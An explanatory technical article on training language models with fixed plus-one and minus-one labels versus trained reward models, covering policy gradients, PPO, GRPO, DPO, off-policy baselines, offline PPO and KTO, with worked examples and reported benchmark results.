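# Fixed plus-one and minus-one labels versus trained reward models in language-model alignment

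## The two training signals and how they reach the model

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. That training makes it good at continuing text, but it may continue a question with another question instead of an answer. Developers therefore train the model further, in a stage called post-training. Much of this stage uses judgements, in which a person or another AI system reads an answer and accepts or rejects it. The best-known way of using such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

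A developer with a set of accepted and rejected answers can use it in two ways. One is to label each accepted answer +1 and each rejected one -1, and train the language model on those labels. The other is to train a separate network, a reward model, to predict the judgements, and then use it to score answers that no one has judged.

### One judgement

Suppose someone asks a model why the sky is blue. One answer is that air scatters blue light more than red light, and another is that the sky reflects the sea. An annotator accepts the first and rejects the second. The prompt and its two marked answers form a preference pair. In papers, x denotes the prompt and y denotes an answer.

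A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply judges it on its own, without comparing it to another. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) names two losses, KTO and BCO, that can train on such labels. Other judgements start out more detailed than a yes or a no but lose some of that detail before either kind of training begins. In Anthropic's early RLHF work, Lambert notes, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, and the researchers reduced it to a binary signal before training the reward model. In *Tülu 3*, an openly published post-training recipe, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rate four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They averaged each answer's ratings, took the answer with the highest average as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from those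 with lower averages.

"Accepted" in a preference pair also doesn't necessarily mean good. Lambert points out that the accepted answer is often just better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. The sea answer could have won against an even worse one. A developer who turns a pair into +1 and -1 therefore treats one comparison as two separate judgments of quality. A thumbs-up is somewhat better evidence that an answer is good in its own right.

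### From a number to a change in the model

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The product of these probabilities along an answer y is the probability of the whole answer, π(y | x). Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution over actions the policy, and both training signals change it. Before any accept-or-reject training, developers usually put the model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce good example answers token by token. They then freeze a copy, called the reference model or π_ref, and use it to measure how far the policy drifts during later training.

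The basic rule for turning a reward into a change of the policy is the policy gradient. For an answer y with reward r,

change in parameters ∝ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the answer fastest. A positive reward moves the parameters that way and makes the answer more likely. A negative reward moves them the opposite way. The size of the reward sets the size of the push.

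The rule follows from differentiating the policy's expected reward. For a given prompt x, the expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) · r(x, y) over all possible answers y. Because ∇π = π · ∇ log π, the gradient of this sum equals the average of r · ∇ log π over answers drawn from the policy. There are too many possible answers to sum over, but we can estimate the gradient by sampling a few answers, scoring them and averaging r · ∇ log π over them.

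In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write most training methods in this form. Each method multiplies ∇ log π by a coefficient, and the methods differ in the coefficient and in where the answers come from. Supervised fine-tuning has a coefficient of 1 for every example. Fixed labels give +1 for the scattering answer and -1 for the sea answer every time the trainer revisits them.

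A trained reward model extends annotators' judgements to answers they never saw. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and its training widens the gap between its scores for the accepted and the rejected answer. After that it can score any text. Suppose the policy writes a new answer about the sky that mentions scattering but attributes it to dust. The reward model might return 0.7, which takes the place of r.

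The calculation above averages over answers from the current policy. With fixed labels, the answers instead come from a stored dataset, and other models often generated them. The update still makes accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, but it no longer estimates the gradient of the policy's expected reward.

Subtracting a baseline from the rewards can change what the model learns when the answers come from a stored dataset. Raw rewards give a noisy signal, so most methods use the advantage, which is the reward minus an estimate of the policy's average reward for that prompt. If the answers are sampled from the policy, this subtraction doesn't change the expected update, because probabilities always add up to 1 and the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own answers is therefore zero. Labels of +1 and -1, 2 and 0, or 0 and -2 then produce the same update on average.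 On a stored dataset, the three pairs have different effects. Training with 2 and 0 only imitates the accepted answers, while training with 0 and -2 only suppresses the rejected ones.

### PPO and GRPO in outline

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the standard algorithm of early RLHF. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a fourth network beside the policy, the reference model and the reward model, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward to expect. The advantage A of a token comes from comparing those estimates with the reward that arrived. PPO then takes several update steps on the same batch of answers, and to keep the policy from running away during those steps it tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it. The objective for each token is

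min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 - ε, 1 + ε) · A )

with ε a small number. Once the ratio has left the band in the direction that the advantage favours, the gradient for that token is zero. Nothing in the formula depends on where A came from, so a trainer can also feed it stored labels.

The value model is about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when the only score arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to do without it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in the DeepSeekMath training run, and each answer's advantage is

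A = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation

which then applies to every token of that answer. Take a group of eight in which a checker accepts two answers and rejects six. With rewards of +1 and -1 the mean is -0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so an accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and a rejected one about -0.58. Rewards of 1 and 0 give exactly the same advantages. Under GRPO the choice of the two numbers hardly matters, so long as the better answer has the larger one, whereas on a stored dataset without a baseline it decides what the training does.

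### The KL penalty and the best policy under it

Reward is seldom the only thing that developers optimise. The usual RLHF objective is

average reward - β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero while the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two come apart, and β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. In RLHF with PPO the penalty usually enters the reward token by token, and GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. It is no longer universal. Lambert reports that many teams that train models for reasoning turn it off.

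The objective has an exact solution. For a given reward, reference model and β, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the reference model produces an acceptable answer 20% of the time, and every acceptable answer earns +1 while every other answer earns -1. The odds of acceptance start at 1 to 4, and the best policy multiplies them by exp(2/β). The acceptance rate rises to about 65% with β = 1 and about 93% with β = 0.5. Two answers that both earn +1 get the same factor, so their relative frequency stays as it was in the reference model. If a reward model instead scored them 1.5 and 0.5, the first would become more frequent relative to the second.

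The solution assumes that every possible answer has a reward. A reward model supplies one, good or bad, but a file with two labelled answers about the sky covers only those two. How training on that file changes the probability of any other answer depends on how the network generalises from the two labelled ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, uses the formula for the best policy to train on pairs without a separate reward model. They solved the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and put this into the loss that normally trains a reward model. The prompt term cancels, because that loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. With y_w for the accepted answer, y_l for the rejected one and σ for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range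 from 0 to 1, the DPO loss for one pair is

-log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] - β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

DPO's gradient raises the log-probability of the accepted answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the same weight on both. The weight is large when the policy favours the rejected answer relative to the reference model, and it shrinks towards zero as the policy shifts further towards the accepted one. The judgements are therefore fixed, but their weights are not a constant +1 and -1. DPO works offline, so the policy generates no answers during training and no one scores any.

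### Two questions inside "binary versus learned"

Fixed labels and trained reward models differ in how many values the signal can take and in whether it exists for answers outside the dataset. People often conflate these differences by describing the choice as one between binary and learned rewards. *DeepSeekMath* makes a similar distinction when it classifies training methods separately by data source (a fixed earlier model or the current policy) and reward source (a rule or a trained model).

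| Signal | Values | Available for new answers? | Source of the number during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | Two, such as +1 and -1 | No | The dataset |
| Verdict on a new answer | Two, such as correct and incorrect | Yes, wherever a check is possible | A checking program, a judge model or a user |
| Reward-model score | Any number on a continuous scale | Yes, for any text | A network trained on earlier judgements |

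The usual contrast between fixed labels and reward models obscures the middle row, which Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this setup, a program replaces the reward model. It extracts the final number from a solution to a mathematics problem, compares it with the known answer, and gives a reward of 10 if they match and 0 if they do not. The signal has two values, like a fixed label, but the program can score each new answer the policy writes. Findings about this kind of training therefore provide little evidence about the effect of +1 and -1 labels stored in a file. A dataset of 1-to-5 ratings is the opposite case, because it has several values but does not cover new answers.

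Some training methods also use one signal to support the other. *DeepSeekMath* trained its reward model on data based on rule-based correctness checks, so the model learned to give graded scores from two-valued judgements. The Tülu 3 recipe runs DPO on stored pairs and then reinforcement learning on verdicts. In the reinforcement learning stage, PPO's value model starts from a reward model's weights, but the reward model's scores are not part of the reward.

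### Why the choice matters

The plainest difference is in how much computation the two routes need. Both require judgements, and Lambert estimates that a serious human-data effort costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. RLHF with PPO also keeps four models in memory and has to generate text throughout training. When Lambert and colleagues compared PPO with DPO for preference tuning, PPO took roughly 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. Using a program to judge answers removes the need for a reward model, but the model being trained must still generate new answers.

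It is harder to say which method is more stable. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as complex and often unstable, and a loss on a fixed dataset has fewer parts that can go wrong. But a log-probability has no lower limit, so training with a constant label of -1 can keep lowering a rejected answer's log-probability long after the policy has stopped producing that answer, unless the loss flattens out or something else restrains the update.

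The two signals also expose the policy to different errors. Fixed labels apply only to the answers in the file, so they can't correct a bad habit that appears once the policy writes different answers. A reward model can still score those answers, but the policy learns from its mistaken scores as readily as from its accurate ones. By the formula for the best policy, with β = 0.5, an answer overrated by one point becomes about seven times as likely, relative to the other answers, as it should be.

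## Training directly on fixed plus-one and minus-one labels

The simplest way to use a file of accepted and rejected answers is to put the labels of +1 and -1 straight into the policy gradient. As a loss to minimise, this is

loss = (sum of log π(y | x) over rejected answers) - (sum of log π(y | x) over accepted answers)

The formula is simple, but long training with it tends to damage the model. Much of the research on fixed labels is a search for a small change that prevents this damage while still using the rejected answers.

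### A loss with no floor

A probability can't exceed 1, so a log-probability can't exceed 0. Accepted answers can therefore lower the loss only by a limited amount, while rejected answers can lower it indefinitely. Suppose the policy gives the scattering answer and the sea answer a probability of 10% each. Making the scattering answer certain lowers the loss by 2.3. Cutting the sea answer's probability to 0.1% lowers it by 4.6, and cutting it to one in a billion lowers it by 18.4, although users would hardly notice the difference between those two cuts.

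A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities. The derivative of log π(y) with respect to the logit of y is 1 - π(y). This shrinks to zero as an accepted answer becomes certain, but approaches its maximum of 1 as a rejected answer becomes rare. The loss therefore has its largest gradient on rejected answers that the policy has almost stopped giving.

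Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) make this argument for rewards of +1 and -1 in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm, and "off-policy" means that another policy, perhaps an older copy of the model, wrote the answers. They point out that on-policy training avoids the problem because the policy almost never samples an answer that has a tiny probability, so training doesn't keep pushing its probability down.

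The researchers tested the plain method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each solution +1 or -1 based on its final answer. The researchers then trained the model for one pass over these stored solutions, with no KL penalty and no baseline. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed as the model moved away from the version that wrote the solutions. By the end, most outputs no longer contained the phrase "The answer is", which the program needs in order to find the final answer.

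The damage may show up on only some benchmarks. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried several variants of a loss for accept-or-reject labels in *KTO*, one of which reduces to weighting each answer by a constant +1 or -1. They used it to train the model Zephyr-β-SFT for one pass over UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 46.3 to 6.1. But its GSM8K score rose from 39.0 to 42.0 and its score on the knowledge test MMLU barely changed, so a developer who tested only mathematics and general knowledge would have seen a modest improvement.

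### What a constant added to the reward does offline

One common repair is to subtract a baseline b from every label, so that accepted answers count as 1 - b and rejected ones as -1 - b. With stored answers, this changes the average update. If μ is the distribution that produced the file, subtracting b adds the term

-b · (average of ∇ log π(y | x) over answers drawn from μ)

The average in brackets is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the whole file, including the rejected answers. A negative b therefore adds some imitation of the data, and a positive b subtracts some. Le Roux and colleagues write the same result as a KL term that pulls the policy towards μ when b is negative and pushes it away when b is positive. The term is zero while the policy matches μ and grows as the policy diverges from it, so a badly chosen baseline may do no harm early in a run but a lot of harm later.

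Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where the policy ends up for each baseline b. They analysed a simplified policy with a separate logit for each answer, trained on data in which every possible answer occurs. If b is below the average reward in the data, training converges to a policy whose average reward is at least as high as the data's and which can still give several different answers. If b equals or exceeds that average, the policy generally ends up giving only one answer.

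If two accepted answers make up 30% and 20% of the entries in a file and one rejected answer makes up the other 50%, the average label is 0. With b = -1, the rejected answer has no weight, and the policy gives the accepted answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, preserving their original ratio. With b = -0.5, Arnal's formula gives 65% and 35%. With b = 0, which leaves the labels unchanged, the more common accepted answer takes all the probability only because it appears more often in the file, even though both accepted answers have the same +1 label.

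Each preference pair contains one accepted and one rejected answer, so raw labels of +1 and -1 average 0, which puts training at the point of collapse.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the arithmetic behind this boundary for rewards of 1 and 0. If p is the share of accepted answers, the average reward is also p. With that average as the baseline, each accepted answer has weight 1 - p and each rejected one has weight -p. Multiplied by their shares of the data, these weights become p(1 - p) and -p(1 - p), which cancel. Lowering the baseline by a small amount d leaves a net positive weight of d per answer, which keeps the policy near the data.

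Arnal and colleagues first checked the theory on a toy problem with 100 actions, each with its own reward. The average reward in the data was about 0.54. Results improved as the baseline rose towards that value, but at 0.54 the policy was left using only one action. Forty rounds of retraining on data from the latest policy did not recover the lost actions.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on MATH, a set of school competition problems, with +1 for a correct solution and -1 for an incorrect one. An older copy of the model wrote eight solutions per problem, and they replaced it with the current model every 250 steps. The baseline was the average reward of the eight solutions plus a fixed shift. All seven Llama runs collapsed with a shift of 0, but training remained stable with a shift of -0.1. On a problem that the model solves half the time, that shift changes the weights from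 +1 and -1 to +1.1 and -0.9.

There is less evidence that the shift improves final accuracy. Arnal and colleagues found that their lowered baseline learned faster than GRPO on stale data and reached higher final accuracy, but they asked for further tests. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), an outside comparison, reported an average of 48.4 for the lowered baseline and 46.4 for GRPO across seven mathematics benchmarks. The lowered baseline scored higher on four of them, but GRPO scored higher on the three drawn from the AMC and AIME competitions.

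### When the best policy stays put

At a minimum, a training method should not change the best policy once training has reached it. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, studied a broad class of off-policy updates and found only two ways to meet this condition.

Importance weighting corrects for training on another policy's answers by multiplying each answer's update by the ratio π(y | x) / μ(y | x), where π is the policy being trained and μ is the policy that generated the data. This recovers the on-policy gradient on average. But the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its per-token ratios, so its variance typically grows exponentially with the answer's length.

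The alternative is a KL penalty with the right baseline. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that

r(x, y) - β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

has the same value for every answer to a prompt. In the earlier example, the reference model gave an acceptable answer 20% of the time, and with β = 1 the best policy did so about 65% of the time. An accepted answer then has a penalised reward of 1 - 1.18 = -0.18. For a rejected answer it is -1 + 0.82, which is also -0.18. Subtracting the group's average leaves an advantage of zero for every answer, and training stops there whichever policy wrote the data. Without the penalty, accepted answers keep a higher reward than rejected ones however good the policy becomes, and the updates go on.

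Cao and colleagues also explain that a slightly lower baseline can help because it adds a supervised fine-tuning term. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives the same explanation. The term keeps the policy from drifting towards answers outside the data, whose quality nobody has checked. Cao and colleagues prove a guarantee that, with only the group average as baseline, requires data covering every policy the training might choose. Lowering the baseline reduces this requirement to covering only the policy one hopes to match. These results assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which no one can count on with a large network.

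### Letting the negative push fade

A lower baseline weakens every rejected example from the start of training. Le Roux and colleagues object that a baseline fully guarantees stability only at b = -1, where rejected answers have no effect on training. This is compatible with Arnal's theorem, in which the policy converges for baselines between -1 and the average reward while some of its logits keep growing. That growth is harmless when each answer has its own logit, but it may not be in a neural network, which uses the same parameters for all its answers.

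Le Roux and colleagues propose TOPR, which keeps the full weight on accepted answers and multiplies the weight on each rejected answer by π/μ, capped at 1, where π is the answer's current probability and μ is its probability when the data were written. A rejected answer that has become half as likely therefore gets half the weight. Reducing a rejected answer's probability to zero then lowers the loss by only a finite amount, so the loss has a lower bound.

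On GSM8K, TOPR kept improving where the plain method collapsed, and it ended well above DPO. Training only on the correct solutions was also stable but reached substantially lower accuracy. The incorrect solutions helped most with problems for which the model had previously found few or no correct solutions.

Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance between the labels. With baseline b and a share p of accepted answers, the effective share of positive examples is

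p(1 - b) / [ p(1 - b) + (1 - p)(1 + b) ]

TOPR did best when accepted answers carried around 10% to 20% of the total weight, whether 10% or 50% of the solutions in the dataset were correct. In a balanced dataset, that means weighting each rejected answer four to nine times as heavily as each accepted one. Arnal instead recommends giving more weight to accepted answers. The advice probably differs because TOPR's negative weights shrink as the model becomes less likely to produce the rejected answers, so a trainer can use large ones, while Arnal's stay constant until fresh data arrive.

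TOPR requires the probability of each stored answer under the model that wrote it. Le Roux and colleagues had these probabilities because their own model had written the solutions. A preference dataset often mixes answers from several models and people, so the probabilities may not exist. The trainer can still compare the policy's probabilities with those of its frozen starting point.

### Offline PPO, step by step

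In 2024, before either of these analyses, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the reward model's scores with fixed plus-one and minus-one labels. They ran PPO on stored preference data, without generating new answers, and called the method offline PPO.

Each preference pair is first split into two examples, with a reward of +1 for the accepted answer and -1 for the rejected one. In ordinary PPO, the ratio ρ compares the policy with the recent version that generated the current batch. Offline PPO replaces that version with the reference model, which is never updated.

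All ratios start at 1, which puts accepted and rejected answers on a common scale. *ASymPO* (2026) describes how training can become unstable without such a reference. Even if the advantages within a group add up to zero, accepted and rejected answers enter the loss at different log-probability scales, so their contributions don't cancel.

A value head serves the same purpose as PPO's value model. It is a small three-layer network that takes the policy's internal state at each token and predicts the discounted sum of future rewards. In the simplest form, without discounting, the advantage is the label minus this prediction. If the head predicts 0.6 partway through an answer, the advantage at that token is 0.4 if the answer was accepted and -1.6 if it was rejected. The second value is larger in magnitude because the prediction was further from the label.

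Ethayarajh and colleagues detached the head from the policy so that its prediction errors train only the head. Results were worse when those errors also changed the policy. The head is a learned predictor of human judgement, but unlike a reward model, it processes only the stored answers.

They also added a KL penalty, which made training more stable. They estimated it from the tokens in the stored answers, as the average difference between the policy's log-probability and the reference model's. The estimate is rough because it averages over those answers instead of the policy's own, and it can be negative. They preferred it to calculating over all possible next tokens because they suspected that the model's probabilities for the other tokens were poorly calibrated.

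### Where clipping stops the learning

PPO's objective for a token is the smaller of ρ · A and clip(ρ) · A, where clip(ρ) typically limits ρ to between 0.8 and 1.2. If the reference never changes, this band would limit the policy's movement over the entire training run instead of a single round. When Le Roux and colleagues ran PPO with the usual band on their stored GSM8K solutions, most examples soon left the band and accuracy improved little. Ethayarajh and colleagues widened the band to between 0.25 and 4.

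For example, a token in an accepted answer might have an advantage of +1 and a probability of 5% under the reference model. Until the policy raises that probability to 20%, the ratio ρ is below 4 and the objective equals ρ, so training makes the token more likely. Above 20%, the objective takes the smaller, clipped value, which stays at 4, so the gradient is zero.

Suppose a token in a rejected answer has an advantage of -1 and a reference probability of 20%. The objective is -ρ, and training lowers the token's probability until it reaches 5%, where the ratio ρ is 0.25. Lowering the probability further leaves the objective at -0.25.

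The gradient of ρ is ρ · ∇ log π, so the ratio also sets the strength of the push inside the band. These are the multipliers on ∇ log π:

| Ratio to the reference model | Accepted token, advantage +1 | Rejected token, advantage -1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | -0.5 |
| 1 | +1 | -1 |
| 3 | +3 | -3 |
| 5 | 0 | -5 |

Clipping stops updates to a token's probability only after it has moved far in the intended direction. A rejected token that has become five times as likely still gets a strong push down. An accepted token that has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability gets only a weak push up, so it recovers slowly. TOPR avoids this slow recovery by keeping the full weight on accepted answers. The upper limit has no effect on common tokens, since a token that starts at 40% can never become four times as likely.

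The limit is also much looser for a whole answer than for a token. If each of the 100 tokens in a rejected answer falls to a quarter of its starting probability, the answer becomes about 10^60 times less likely. Updates for other examples can also push a token's probability past the limit, because they change the same parameters, and the clipped objective has no gradient there to bring it back. The KL penalty is therefore still useful alongside clipping.

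### The 2024 comparison with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined the preference datasets Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the answers that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. Humans wrote many of the targets, so a win rate of 50% was hard to reach.

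Offline PPO did as well as DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it did significantly worse. It was sensitive to its hyperparameters and sometimes unstable, though less so than ordinary RLHF. In the lecture slides *Human-Aware Losses for Alignment*, Ethayarajh calls the method "dummy RLHF" and contrasts its success with the conventional view that alignment depends on learning a reward.

Most of the ties are weak evidence that the two methods work equally well. Four of the seven models have at most 7 billion parameters, and at that size neither method improved much on supervised fine-tuning alone, so their results would be close in any case. The informative results are the ties on Pythia-12B and Llama-13B and the loss on Llama-30B, which is the largest model and the only one that showed a clear difference.

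The comparison was also with DPO, which likewise trains on stored pairs without a separate reward model. It supports the claim that crude labels can do about as well as a preference loss on the same data, provided the rest of the method limits their effect. It can't show that reward models are unnecessary, because no model in the comparison generated new answers during training and had a reward model score them.

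### Earlier and later evidence

Researchers had used good-or-bad signals on text models before this. Unlikelihood training, introduced in 2019, lowers the probability p of an unwanted token by maximising log(1 - p). This objective reaches its maximum at p = 0, so training can't increase it without limit. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that a 2023 study found it less effective than putting a "good" or "bad" marker before each training text and then prompting the model for "good" text. In machine translation, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, compared logged human ratings with a learned reward. Bandit feedback means that a person judges a single translation without seeing alternatives. Their raters scored 800 translations from 1 to 5. Training directly on the ratings improved the translation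 system, but using a reward estimator trained on the same ratings improved it most, by over 1 point on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. An earlier attempt with 148,000 star ratings from an online shop had failed, probably because the ratings were unreliable. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites it as a case where noise prevented learning completely.

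Later work also took a less optimistic view of offline PPO. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), two of whom had worked on the 2024 experiment, accept that online training, in which the policy keeps generating new answers to be judged, can achieve better results. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to follow instructions, the online versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. They then trained on stored data again, but regularly replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, which offline PPO never does, and clipped each token's log-probability ratio before it entered the loss. With both changes the gap disappeared, but only when the stored answers were already fairly likely under the reference model at the start of training.

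## Losses designed for accept-or-reject labels

Offline PPO on labels of +1 and -1 needs clipping and a KL penalty to limit the damage from those labels. In the same 2024 paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), whose loss function itself limits each label's effect on the model. KTO trains on single answers marked accepted or rejected, so it doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) appeared the same year and uses the same kind of data. Neither method trains a reward model or generates new answers.

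### KTO term by term

KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gambles. People see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO applies a similar value curve to answers instead of money.

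The quantity that replaces money is the log-ratio

r = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

which is positive if the policy has become more likely than the reference model to give the answer. DPO uses the same log-ratio.

The reference point z0 is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average of r over the policy's own answers. The difference z = r - z0 measures how much more an answer's log-probability has risen, relative to the reference model, than the average for the policy's answers.

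Computing z0 exactly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow, so KTO estimates it from mismatched pairs. Within each small batch, it matches every prompt with the answer to another prompt, so the question about the sky might get an answer about cooking pasta. It averages the log-ratios of these pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoided the correctly matched answers because people have often picked them as clearly good or clearly bad examples, which gives them unusually large log-ratios. The estimate is biased but takes little computation. No gradient passes through it, so it affects how strongly an example pushes the policy but not the direction of the push.

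A logistic curve then turns z into a value:

value of an accepted answer = λ_D · σ(βz)

value of a rejected answer = λ_U · σ(-βz)

The loss for each answer is its weight λ minus its value. KTO computes the value with a logistic curve because Tversky and Kahneman's original curve, which raises gains and losses to a power, was numerically unstable in training. The logistic curve has a similar shape, and β sets how soon it flattens. The weights λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones replace the original loss-aversion coefficient. Both are 1 by default, so KTO has no loss aversion unless they are changed.

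### How the push fades

Differentiating the loss gives the update for one answer:

change in parameters ∝ ± λ · β · σ(βz) · (1 - σ(βz)) · ∇ log π(y | x)

with a plus for accepted answers and a minus for rejected ones. With β = 0.1 and z = 0, σ(βz) is 0.5 and the product σ(βz)(1 - σ(βz)) is 0.25, its maximum. At z = 40, σ(4) is 0.982 and the product is about 0.018, one fourteenth of the maximum. An answer can reach z = 40 without any dramatic change in its wording. If z0 is zero and the answer has 200 tokens, each token needs to become only about 22% more likely on average.

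The product is just as small at z = -40, where the policy has moved away from an accepted answer. DPO's loss, -log σ, behaves differently there. The table compares the size of each loss's push on an accepted answer with β = 0.1, omitting λ and the common factor β. The middle column applies -log σ to a single answer's z instead of the difference between two answers.

| z | Constant label of +1 | Loss of -log σ(βz) | KTO |
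|---|---|---|---|
| -40 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The columns for rejected answers would mirror these. Under KTO, making a rejected answer less probable can lower the loss by at most λ_U, so the loss has a lower bound, unlike the loss with plain -1 labels.

The reference point shifts examples along this curve. If the policy has drifted until z0 is 10, an accepted answer and a rejected answer that still have r = 0 both have z = -10. The accepted answer must pass through the steepest part of the curve before it saturates, but the rejected answer is already past that part. If training raises r for everything, z0 rises too, so z does not increase for the accepted answers.

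### The 2024 results

Ethayarajh and colleagues split the preference pairs into single labelled answers for KTO, as they had for offline PPO, so KTO and DPO trained on the same text. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO on the Pythia and Llama models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without it, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion. DPO without fine-tuning made the models ramble and invent further turns of the conversation, whereas KTO kept answers at roughly their previous length.

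The largest gap came from training Zephyr-β-SFT for one pass over UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2, in the last column, is a chat benchmark in which a language model judges the answers.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 |
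| KTO, z0 fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with the curve log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |

KTO didn't win everywhere. On TydiQA, a question-answering test in several languages, it scored 31.2 and DPO 36.5.

Every accepted example had a rejected counterpart in the same data, so KTO might have benefited from the pairing without using it explicitly. The researchers checked this by keeping only one answer per prompt. On UltraFeedback, KTO still beat DPO with half the data. On OpenAssistant, the restriction removed 72% of the data, and Mistral 7B trained with KTO had a win rate of 63.1% against the dataset's own answers, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers also discarded up to 90% of the accepted answers before training Llama-7B, and KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all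 the data.

Human judges saw a wider gap between KTO and DPO than GPT-4 did. The researchers sampled 256 conversations from OpenAssistant's test set, dropped those that required specialist knowledge, and had annotators compare each model's reply with the dataset's reply. Over 214 comparisons per model, KTO won 72.9% and DPO won 62.1%, a significant difference. GPT-4 put the win rates at 65.2% and 60.0%, which was not a significant difference.

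The DPO baseline may have been weak, however, because Ethayarajh and colleagues ran it with β = 0.1. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) later searched over many settings and found that DPO worked best on UltraFeedback with β = 0.005 for Mistral 7B, the model family to which Zephyr-β-SFT belongs. They chose that value using chat benchmarks, so it might not close the gap on GSM8K. KTO wasn't at its best either, since it ran at DPO's default learning rate and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend two to ten times the rate that suits DPO.

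### Replacing the curve with a straight line

The last row of the table, the constant-weight variant mentioned earlier, is the most direct test of plain labels. Its value is z for an accepted answer and -z for a rejected one. Because z0 contributes no gradient, the gradient is +∇ log π for an accepted answer and -∇ log π for a rejected one. The data, starting model and reference model are the same as for standard KTO, so only the shape of the value curve differs.

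That change alone lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 6.1 and the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 42.0. No serious damage was visible on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 10.3, higher than DPO's 7.8.

It's unclear what the model lost. BIG-Bench Hard counts only exact matches, so the model may have stopped giving answers in the expected form, as happened when Le Roux and colleagues trained on stored solutions with plain labels. But the model still scored above its starting point on GSM8K, which also counts exact matches. The result comes from a single model and dataset, so the 6.1 figure is better evidence that constant weights can do severe damage than of how much damage they usually do.

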